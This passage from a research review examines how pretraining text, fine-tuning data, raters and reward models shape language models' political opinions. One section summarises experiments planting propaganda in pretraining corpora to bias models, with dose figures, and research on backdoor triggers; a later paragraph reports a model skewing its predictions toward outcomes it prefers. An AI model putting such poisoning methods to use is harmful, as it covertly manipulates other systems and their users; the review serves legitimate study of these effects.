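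Fine-tuning can also bring modern views back in, because a modern person or model who writes the example answers may use modern ideas even when imitating an older style. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They built the example answers from passages in old documents, allowing only words from the passage and a short list of common function words such as "the" and "this". Keeping modern text out of pretraining is difficult too. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can correctly name the US president in 1936, even though its corpus should end before 1931.

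The way researchers ask questions may matter as much for historical models as it does for modern ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities of possible answers, but commercial models did better when they wrote their own answers. A poll of a historical model might therefore be more accurate if it used the probabilities of complete answers instead of free text.

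The most promising comparison is between Talkie and a second version that its developers trained on modern web text, with the same architecture and training budget. Researchers could ask both base models the same questions to see how changing an entire corpus affects a model's opinions, but they could not tell which documents were responsible because the two corpora differ in almost every way.

### Share, number and distinctiveness

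How much text it takes to change an opinion depends on what makes text influential. Suppose a researcher adds 1,000 documents with the same viewpoint to a corpus, then adds the same documents to a corpus ten times as large:

| If influence depends on | Effect in the larger corpus | Consequence for the diffuse account |
|---|---|---|
| The share of the corpus | About a tenth as large | Supports it, since any small set of documents matters little |
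| The number of documents | About the same | Contradicts it if a small number is enough to change a broad trait |
| How distinctive the documents are | Depends on their wording and on how much other text covers the subject | Limits it, since some documents matter far more than others |

The strong version of the mirror hypothesis requires that the influence of a set of texts on a model's opinions depend on its share of the training text relevant to the question.

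Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that propaganda on public websites could get through a developer's filters and affect a model. To measure the effect, they trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text that included a small amount of planted material favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the same company than to identical statements with the names swapped.

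Without the planted text, the largest model favoured that company in 52.5% of comparisons. This rose to 63.7% when planted text made up one token in 100,000, 71.2% at one in 10,000, and 71.5% at one in 1,000. The smallest amount of planted text therefore raised the rate by 11.2 percentage points, while the last tenfold increase added only 0.3. This is far from the proportional response that the strong mirror hypothesis would predict if the whole corpus were the right comparison.

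The smallest model needed about ten times the share of planted text to shift as much as the largest. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest. The two models therefore shifted by similar amounts after training on roughly similar amounts of planted text. The number of times a message appears in training may matter more than its share of the corpus, but larger models may also be easier to influence, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

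Graf and colleagues also cite earlier research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In that research, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed small and nearly constant as models and corpora grew. Backdoors are a special case, so this is weaker evidence against the diffuse account than it first appears. If a trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, the model can learn how to respond to it only from the planted documents, even though they are a tiny share of the corpus.

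An opinion on abortion or taxation is different because millions of other documents discuss the subject. Preferences between two aircraft makers probably fall in between. People write a great deal about Boeing and Airbus but less often say directly which is better. The planted text may therefore have been a large share of the relevant text. If so, a big response to a small amount of planted text would fit the mirror hypothesis. Testing this would require counting the existing comparisons between the two companies.

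The results may have levelled off at about 72% because larger doses of the planted text only repeated the same 40 short examples for each pair of companies. After enough repetition, a model would have little more to learn from them about new comparisons. Adding different articles instead might have continued to change its answers.

In the Chinese experiment, scripted news changed the model more than the same number of other state-controlled news documents on similar topics, which is some evidence that distinctive wording matters. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. But scripted articles may also praise the government more strongly, which could explain their larger effect. Researchers could separate the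 effects of wording and content by rewriting the articles in many different ways while keeping their claims the same.

The scripted articles also show that influence can be spread over many documents and still come from a single source. CulturaX contains 3.1 million documents with state-coordinated text, so deleting any hundred of them would probably change nothing, as the diffuse account predicts. But many of the articles repeat scripts from the same central authorities, so the decisions of a few officials could shape a model's view of the Chinese government through millions of documents.

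How long such an influence lasts may depend on later training. Graf and colleagues gave their models supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples that didn't contain the planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift from the largest dose, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. But in the Chinese experiment the effect was still large after fine-tuning, perhaps because the fine-tuning was in English and did little to change the opinions the model gave when questioned in Chinese.

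## How fine-tuning changes which groups a model resembles

Most people only talk to fine-tuned models, which can answer polls very differently from base models. In the best-known comparison, OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) tested the four base models and five fine-tuned ones, four from OpenAI and one from AI21 Labs.

### OpinionQA's fine-tuned models

Santurkar and colleagues described OpenAI's fine-tuned models as closest to liberal, well-educated, well-paid and often nonreligious people. These are the scores for text-davinci-003, the newest of these models, and for the base model davinci, where 1 is a perfect match with the group.

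| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
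| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | −0.093 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | −0.046 |

Davinci matched liberals and the very conservative about equally well, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.060 higher for liberals. The order of the income and education groups reversed.

Text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did, including liberals. Its scores fell least for atheists, liberals and postgraduates, which is easy to misread as a move toward liberals.

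Some of the difference between the two models could come from pretraining, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. Still, the gap between the scores for liberals and the very conservative grew with each release, from 0.002 in davinci to 0.018, 0.033 and 0.060 in the three text-davinci models.

AI21's fine-tuned model changed much less. Its score for the very conservative fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while its score for liberals went from 0.786 to 0.788. It still resembled people on low incomes more than people on high ones, and Santurkar and colleagues grouped its behaviour with that of the base models. But its score for liberals was now higher than its score for the very conservative, and the gap between the two scores shifted half as far as it did between davinci and text-davinci-003.

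A fine-tuned model can score lower than its base model without differing much politically. OpenAI's smallest fine-tuned model, text-ada-001, scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower than the base model ada for every ideological group, and its five scores were within 0.02 of each other.

### Shift and collapse

These scores combine two changes that are easy to confuse: a shift, where a model's average answer moves toward one side, and a collapse, where its answers concentrate on a single option.

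Suppose 75% of liberals and 30% of conservatives answer "yes" to a question, and a base model gives "yes" a probability of 55%. Fine-tuning could change its scores in either of these ways:

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Score for liberals | Score for conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After a shift | 70% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| After a collapse | 99% | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The shift makes the model match liberals better, but the collapse makes it match liberals worse and conservatives much worse. This resembles what happened with text-davinci-003.

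A collapse also moves the average answer to a single question, but it doesn't necessarily move the average over many questions. If a base model leans slightly left on half of the questions and slightly right on the other half, a collapse would make it very left-wing on the first half and very right-wing on the second, but its overall average would stay in the centre.

Text-davinci-003's answer probabilities are direct evidence that it had collapsed. It typically gave one option a probability of more than 99%, even on contentious subjects where people within every group disagree. Santurkar and colleagues also compared it with exaggerated versions of the human groups, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, its answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. For example, it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability of over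 99%, a level of agreement that no real group of liberals would reach.

The result therefore depends heavily on the measure. Text-davinci-003 represents Democrats very well if we look only at each group's most common answer, but worse than davinci does if we compare the full opinion distributions.

### Playing a group, and changing sides between topics

A collapse would matter less if users could undo it by telling the model whose views to express. In Santurkar and colleagues' imitation test, which kept the best of three prompts for each question, the fine-tuned text-davinci-003 did worse than the base model davinci. It scored 0.773 to davinci's 0.828 when imitating liberals, and 0.748 to 0.845 when imitating conservatives. Davinci's scores probably benefited from its fairly even spread of answers, which is never very far from any group's. AI21's fine-tuned model imitated both groups slightly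 better than its base model did, so fine-tuning doesn't always make imitation worse.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of fine-tuning on imitation more directly. They fine-tuned three models to prefer one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics they had not seen in training. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to.

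Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the view in the instructions, not because they refused to give it. Extra training on identifying the answers restored much of the lost ability, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined eventually. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how much a fine-tuned model has lost. Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided training, so their results don't show how much commercial models have changed in this way.

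Text-davinci-003 leaned liberal overall, but both it and text-davinci-002 were closest to conservatives on topics such as religion. The group that text-davinci-003 matched best overall was also its best match on 57.5% of individual topics, compared with 56% for davinci and 40.5% for text-davinci-001. A model's overall liberal lean is therefore a poor guide to its answers on a particular topic.

According to Santurkar and colleagues, the fine-tuned models, like the base models, represented people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent worshippers poorly. But the pattern was weaker in text-davinci-003. Its score for people aged 65 or over was 0.698, compared with 0.700 for people under 30 and 0.696 for those aged 50 to 64. The oldest group caught up because the scores of the other age groups fell further. People who attend religious services more than once a week still had the lowest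 score of any attendance group, at 0.689, but the score for people who never attend was only 0.011 higher.

### Political tests and free text

Santurkar and colleagues cite a 2022 study that had already found a lean to the left in fine-tuned models. In that study, Perez and colleagues used language models to write the questions, and models trained with human feedback often gave left-leaning answers, for instance on gun rights.

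Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 online political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, which is left-wing and socially liberal. Most of the other tests gave similar results, but the Nolan Test classified most of the models as centrists.

Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the political centre, almost exactly where random answers would put them. Rozado called this inconclusive as evidence that fine-tuning created the lean. About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. Even when the software found an answer in a base model's reply, it often differed from Rozado's own reading of the reply. Rozado also thought the base models scored near the centre because their left-wing and right-wing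 answers cancelled out.

A year later, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) added three measures based on free text. The models wrote policy recommendations and commentary on public figures. Rozado compared the models' wording with speeches by Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the recommendations leaned left or right and how favourably the models described 290 public figures.

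The chat models leaned left on all three measures. The base models also leaned left, but more mildly, and they again scored in the centre on the political tests. When Rozado combined the measures, every base model leaned less than the least biased chat model.

The free-text results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens an existing lean, but each measure has weaknesses. Democrats' favourite phrases include "health insurance" and "domestic violence", which may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". Base models also write a lot of incoherent text. If this hid some of their lean, fine-tuning might have made the lean easier to measure without making it much stronger.

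*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a similar result from Faulborn and colleagues, who found in 2025 that base models often took fairly neutral positions, while instruction-tuned models were further left on both economic and cultural issues.

Fine-tuning can also make models more likely to avoid taking sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported, opposed or were neutral toward each one. In three matched pairs, neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. If a model always chooses the middle option on a scale, its average looks moderate, but its answers vary no more than those of a model that always chooses the most liberal option.

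Lyman and colleagues found a case in which fine-tuning reduced a difference that favoured Democrats. They had models play 1,322 real survey respondents and list four words describing each party. The respondents had used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats, and the base models did the same. The fine-tuned versions wrote more positive words and avoided extreme ones, which made the gap much smaller but also made the models less accurate about what people think of the parties.

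Lyman and colleagues gave the base and fine-tuned versions of models the same unfinished statements of opinion. About 40% of the fine-tuned models' completions, compared with 1% of the base models', contained moral commentary, which a multiple-choice poll cannot record.

### How much of the change survives the entropy artefact

A model with no measurable lean appears to resemble the most divided groups, so davinci's apparent closeness to people with low incomes and to moderates is an unreliable baseline for judging the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have given davinci a lean on these questions where it had no measurable one, rather than turning a model that resembled poorer Americans into one that resembled richer ones.

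The artefact can't explain the lean of text-davinci-003 in the same way, because that model was hardly ever undecided. If a model is certain of its answer to a yes/no question, its score for a group is the share of the group that agrees with it. If every question were like this, a gap of 0.060 would mean that, on average, 6 percentage points more liberals than very conservative people agreed with the model. A model that chose its answers at random would agree with both groups about equally often.

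The ranking of groups stayed largely the same when Santurkar and colleagues randomized the order of the answer options, which is good evidence that the content of the answers mattered. Some answers could still come from a tendency to pick one position in the list, if that position happened to hold the liberal answer more often.

The small change in AI21's model is harder to interpret. That model assigned a probability of 13.1% to the option to refuse, and text-ada-001 assigned it 16.4%. Both figures are typical of base models, while the three text-davinci models were all below 4%. AI21's model may have kept spreading probability across the answer options after fine-tuning, in which case OpinionQA couldn't have detected much of a political change even if there was one.

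The free-text interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues offer another comparison. These are the Wasserstein errors of matched models playing two of the groups:

| Model | Very liberal: base | Very liberal: fine-tuned | Very conservative: base | Very conservative: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.492 | 0.611 | 0.503 | 1.021 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.443 | 0.636 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.488 | 0.611 | 0.463 | 0.733 |

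In Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3 32B, fine-tuning increased the error much more for the very conservative than for the very liberal, but in OLMo 3 7B it increased the error about equally for both groups.

A collapse could produce this apparent shift to the left. Very conservative people's answers to these questions were more evenly spread than very liberal people's, so a model that always gives the same answer will tend to be further from very conservative people, even if it picks their most common answer. The models were also playing a role rather than answering by default. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of collapse but only weak evidence of a political shift.

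Rozado's free-text measures are better evidence of a shift, because the models weren't role-playing and chat models leaned further left than base models on each measure. Together with text-davinci-003's one-sided answers, these results make it likely that the political part of OpinionQA's result is real, at least for the chat models of that period.

The evidence on income, education and religion is much weaker. The free-text studies measured political lean, and none tested whether a fine-tuned model writes like a richer or less religious person. In text-davinci-003, the gap between the lowest and highest income groups was only 0.016, and the gap between Protestants and atheists was 0.019. Atheists and postgraduates are more liberal than other Americans on many issues, so a model that had only become more liberal would also move closer to them. To test whether a model resembles postgraduates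 beyond their shared politics, researchers could compare it with liberals who have different levels of education.

### The lean of newer models

More recent tests have mostly replaced polls with tasks closer to what people do with chatbots. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 multi-stage role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven of the models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that this average was not significantly different from zero. No model's score changed by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last, so longer conversations did not produce a different political lean.

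The Washington Post put political questions to six leading chatbots. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most left-leaning answers. Grok and Arya, which their developers present as conservative alternatives, also leaned left more often than not. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides' views in 93% of cases.

Osman and colleagues included another recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in their test with politicians' posts. Most of the models supported Democrats' posts more than Republicans'. Some of this may be a reaction to tone, because the positions that GPT-5.6 Luna opposed included partisan accusations as well as anti-immigrant views. The Democrats were also in opposition when the researchers collected the posts, so a preference for criticism of the government would produce the same result. Another model, DictaLM,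 never opposed any party's posts in the five countries for which the paper gives results, which suggests a habit of agreeing more than a political view.

A model's political lean also depends on its developer. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 19 models wrote about 3,991 political figures and then rated how positive their own descriptions were. Western models were generally more positive about people associated with human rights and inclusion, and Chinese models about people associated with state stability. Among the American models, Gemini favoured progressive values and Grok tended toward conservative nationalism. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Washington Post's result for Grok, since a model can be to the right of other chatbots and still lean left on most questions.

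Most of these tests use language models as judges, but people notice a slant too. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models (reported in Harrison, 2025). A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, so at least part of the slant is a default that is easy to override.

Developers' own evaluations give more favourable results, partly because they measure something else. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and another model grades whether it helped equally well with both. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A model that writes equally good essays for and against abortion rights would get full marks on this test, even if it always chose the liberal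 answer in a poll.

Even-handed models also don't necessarily discuss the other side's arguments. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that in the same evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its responses, slightly less often than Llama 4 (31%).

The choice of grader can also affect the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader on 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

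OpenAI checks individual responses for political bias, such as offering personal opinions, covering only one side or escalating a user's charged language. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 had 30% less bias than earlier models. The model stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but this figure is hard to interpret because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly a tenth of those could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

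Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are for 2025 models that both companies have since replaced. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a more recent test, from the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In it, 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale.

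With memory on, the answers moved toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little less than 0.1 points on the scale. The change came mainly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but it means Democrats and Republicans get slightly different answers from the same model. Tests that ask every question without memory of the user cannot detect this difference.

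## Where the fine-tuning shift comes from

Most developers fine-tune a model to make it helpful and safe, and any change in its politics is a side effect. The example answers used in training may contain opinions, or the raters who judge the model's answers may prefer some opinions to others. Training a model to have certain manners may also give it the opinions of the kind of character who has those manners.

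These causes affect the mirror hypothesis differently. If a model copies opinions from its fine-tuning data, it mirrors that much smaller body of text instead of its pretraining corpus. If fine-tuning selects among the kinds of author the model learned to imitate in pretraining, the opinions still come from the corpus, but only from part of it.

### The example answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked opinions through each stage of fine-tuning. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies as training went on. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

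On immigration, the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model differed between two popular datasets. Training on WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of the model's answers by 0.38, and that share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by a language model, barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

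These changes match the fine-tuning data. Among the training examples that resembled the questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, yet they moved the same base model in different directions, so the examples must have caused much of the change.

It is less clear that example answers explain the shift to the left. WildChat made the models noncommittal. Alpaca's supportive answers may reflect a tendency to agree, which looks liberal on immigration or abortion but would look conservative on border security. Other datasets, such as the strongly left-leaning one used for OLMo 3, may have a more political effect.

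WildChat also shows how opinions can pass from one model to the next. Its answers come from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already fine-tuned, so a model trained on WildChat picks up the results of OpenAI's fine-tuning. This still leaves open where GPT-3.5's opinions came from.

Google DeepMind researchers have found that supervised fine-tuning affects more than opinions. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. But *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, also from Google DeepMind, reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. This suggests that models don't learn such behaviour only from examples that display it.

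### Fine-tuning on a known mix of opinions

Liu and colleagues varied the mix of opinions in the fine-tuning data and compared the resulting models with each other. They could not measure the shift from base to fine-tuned model, because their base models nearly always chose the first option.

They used OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers differ: 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They set some questions aside and wrote 25 rewordings of each of the others. They then built 11 datasets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer by 10 points from one dataset to the next, from 0% to 100%.

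The researchers trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving each supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to a question and learns to favour those with higher rewards than the rest.

A model's agreement score for a group is the number of its answers that match that group's most common answer, divided by the number that match either group's. If a model gives the Democrats' most common answer to 80 questions and the Republicans' to 20, its Democratic agreement score is 0.8. A model amplifies the imbalance in its training data when its score is further from 0.5 than the group's share of the training answers. For example, a model that scores 0.8 after training on 70% Democratic answers has amplified the imbalance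 by 0.1.

All five training sequences amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. The scoring method could produce this by itself. If 70% of a question's rewordings carry the Democrats' answer, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of 70%, but a researcher who records only the most probable answer will see it every time. Liu and colleagues checked for this by using the full answer distributions and still found amplification. They also found it when they mixed in general training data, changed the prompt or started from models that were already fine-tuned.

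Amplification was weakest when GRPO came last. It also weakened when the models reasoned before answering, which kept the scores close to the mix in the data. So a model that reasons first may reproduce the balance of its fine-tuning data quite well, while one that answers directly exaggerates it.

On the questions the researchers had set aside, the scores followed the mix between about 30% and 70%, then levelled off, and on average they were less extreme than the data. These questions are probably the better guide to ordinary fine-tuning, where few examples resemble poll questions. A political lean in fine-tuning data can therefore spread, in a weaker form, to subjects the data never mentions.

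Training methods differed in how easily they could remove a model's existing preference. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have Democratic agreement scores between 0.00 and 0.99, then trained them again on new mixes of data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy to 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to their starting scores, and an extreme copy needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not bring the most partisan copies to 0.5 with any mix.

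Two models with the same score can also differ in how firmly they hold to their answers. The researchers tried to make each model switch to the other party's answers. These are the shares of answers that switched in two of the tests, for models that ended up favouring Democratic answers after two stages of training:

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt demanding the Republican answer | Second stage partly undone |
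|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The prompt almost never made models that had once favoured Republican answers return to them, but scaling down the second stage's changes to their parameters often did. This is partly to be expected, because scaling down those changes undoes the training that changed their preference. Still, the later training had not erased the earlier preference, which an ordinary poll of the model would not have revealed.

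The last experiment may help explain why filtering fails. Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer 5,000 questions each from sets of common-sense puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models moved toward the opinions of the model whose answers they were trained on, even when the two came from different model families. The training data contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train one model on another's answers, so models may pick up some opinions from data that looks neutral.

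Real fine-tuning data is far less concentrated than the data in these experiments, which trained the models on one group's most common answers to poll questions. The results show how opinions in fine-tuning data affect a model, but not how much of the lean in any commercial chatbot came from such data.

### When preference training changes opinions

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that such training aims to produce. With the penalty's strength written as λ, it is

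new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model starts with 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no", and λ is 1. If both answers earn the same reward, nothing changes. If "yes" earns 2 more than "no", its probability rises to 90%, and if it earns 4 more, to 98.5%. A consistent preference among raters for one side could therefore make a model almost certain, as text-davinci-003 was.

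The formula also suggests why preference training can leave a model's opinions unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues further trained their fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In both, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in features such as length and tone. If raters reward both sides of an issue equally, nothing in the training moves the model's stance.

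Some of the resulting changes were not small, although Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback with three methods. PPO is a standard algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO is a simplified variant of DPO.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
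| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The largest of these gains is bigger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration. Most of the gain came from answers that had been neutral, so preference training may have undone some of the caution the models had learned from GPT-3.5.

To test whether the datasets were limiting the change, Bhatia and colleagues made a new one with 9,453 prompts. Each prompt had one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it, and the researchers chose which to mark as preferred. DPO now changed the models' answers much more. When it rewarded support for immigration, which the model already tended to express, the supportive share rose by 0.53. When it rewarded opposition, the model moved partway toward opposition but did not adopt it as its main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO changed almost nothing, which the researchers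 attribute to its penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

Preference training of this kind reweights answers the model could already give, so an answer that starts with almost no probability needs a very large reward to become common. In this sense, preference training selects from what the model has already learned. But the model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, so what it has learned doesn't come only from the pretraining corpus.

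### Raters and reward models

Raters are a plausible source of the shift because they decide which answers a model learns to prefer. Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's newer models resembled shared some traits with the crowdworkers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Those workers were mostly young people with degrees, and OpenAI acknowledged that they did not represent everyone who would use its models.

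This match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the workers caused the shift. They also wrote example answers and followed OpenAI's instructions, so even if they did cause it, it may not have happened through their ratings. A direct test would give different groups of raters the same answers to judge, train a separate model on each group's ratings, and compare the models' opinions.

Raters might pass on their opinions to a model without judging any political answers, if people who share opinions also like similar writing. Researchers tested this by training four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO, each on about 600 ratings from a different country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico). The ratings came only from conversations on neutral subjects. No copy was reliably closer to public opinion in its raters' country than in the other countries. The experiment could easily have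 missed a modest effect, because the model was so small and the ratings so few.

In RLHF, raters' preferences reach the language model through a separate reward model that predicts the raters' scores. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, which GPT-3.5 had written and matched by topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

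The researchers then tried to remove the influence of human preferences. They trained 12 reward models, built on Pythia base models of three sizes, to score true statements above false ones. The training data covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts. Very little of it was political, and the researchers removed what they found. Even so, 11 of the 12 models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

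One explanation is that left-leaning statements are more often accurate than right-leaning ones, at least on subjects like climate change. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. Another possibility is that true and left-leaning statements share stylistic features. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words, and found little sign of it except in the dataset of everyday facts.

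The lean could also have come from Pythia itself, since its corpus, the Pile, leans left. But the Pile also leans left on economic policy, so a lean copied directly from it should probably have favoured the left on taxes too. Training the same base models to reward something unrelated to truth or politics, such as correct spelling, would be a useful control.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found almost the opposite pattern in seven reward models. Elle used each model to score every answer option for 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores to an opinion distribution. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while groups with more extreme political views ranked low. If language models simply adopted the reward models' preferences, fine-tuning should not have brought them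 closer to well-paid liberals with degrees.

However, the entropy artefact may explain both this result and the similar pattern in base models, because the conversion produces a nearly even split when the options' scores are close. Elle tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa-based reward model from the OpenAssistant project, as did Fulay and colleagues, so the choice of models can't fully account for their different results. Direct comparisons between opposing statements seem more trustworthy, because a reward model that scored both sides equally would show no lean.

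Neither study traced a reward model's political lean through to the opinions of an assistant trained with it. The evidence therefore shows that reward models can push a model to the left, but not how strongly they did so in practice.

### Selecting a character from the corpus

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training mostly changes which of them it plays as the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is:

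P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

Characters who would probably have given the answer gain weight, and the others lose it.

Fine-tuning could change a model's political opinions without any political training data. In a hypothetical corpus, 30% of authors explain things patiently. Among these patient authors, 70% support a new policy, compared with 40% of the others, so a model that averages over all authors gives the policy 49% support. Developers then fine-tune the model on a patient answer about gardening, which patient authors are ten times as likely as the others to write. The probability that the Assistant is a patient author rises from 30% to 81%, and support for the policy rises to 64%. After a second such example, support rises to 69%.

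If careful, polite explanations on the internet come disproportionately from liberal graduates, fine-tuning a model to write such explanations would also make it sound more like liberal graduates. This would explain both the fine-tuned models' politics and their apparent resemblance to educated people. The link between style and opinion is speculative, but researchers could look for it in an open corpus by comparing the stances of documents that resemble an assistant's answers with those of other documents.

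There is good evidence that narrow training can make a model adopt a whole character. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, stating that the United States has 38 states. They also cite research that found a direction in models' internal states separating the Assistant from other characters. Along this direction, the Assistant was close to helpful, professional human characters. The direction already existed in the base models.

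Marks and colleagues do not think fine-tuning only reweights existing characters. In one of their tests, a user describes two tasks and is about to flip a coin to choose between them. When heads meant a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and tails meant a harmful one, the model predicted heads with a probability of 88% and tails with 1%. Across variants of this test, the model's predictions favored the outcome it preferred, while its base model's did not. The model was predicting the user's words, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's lines.

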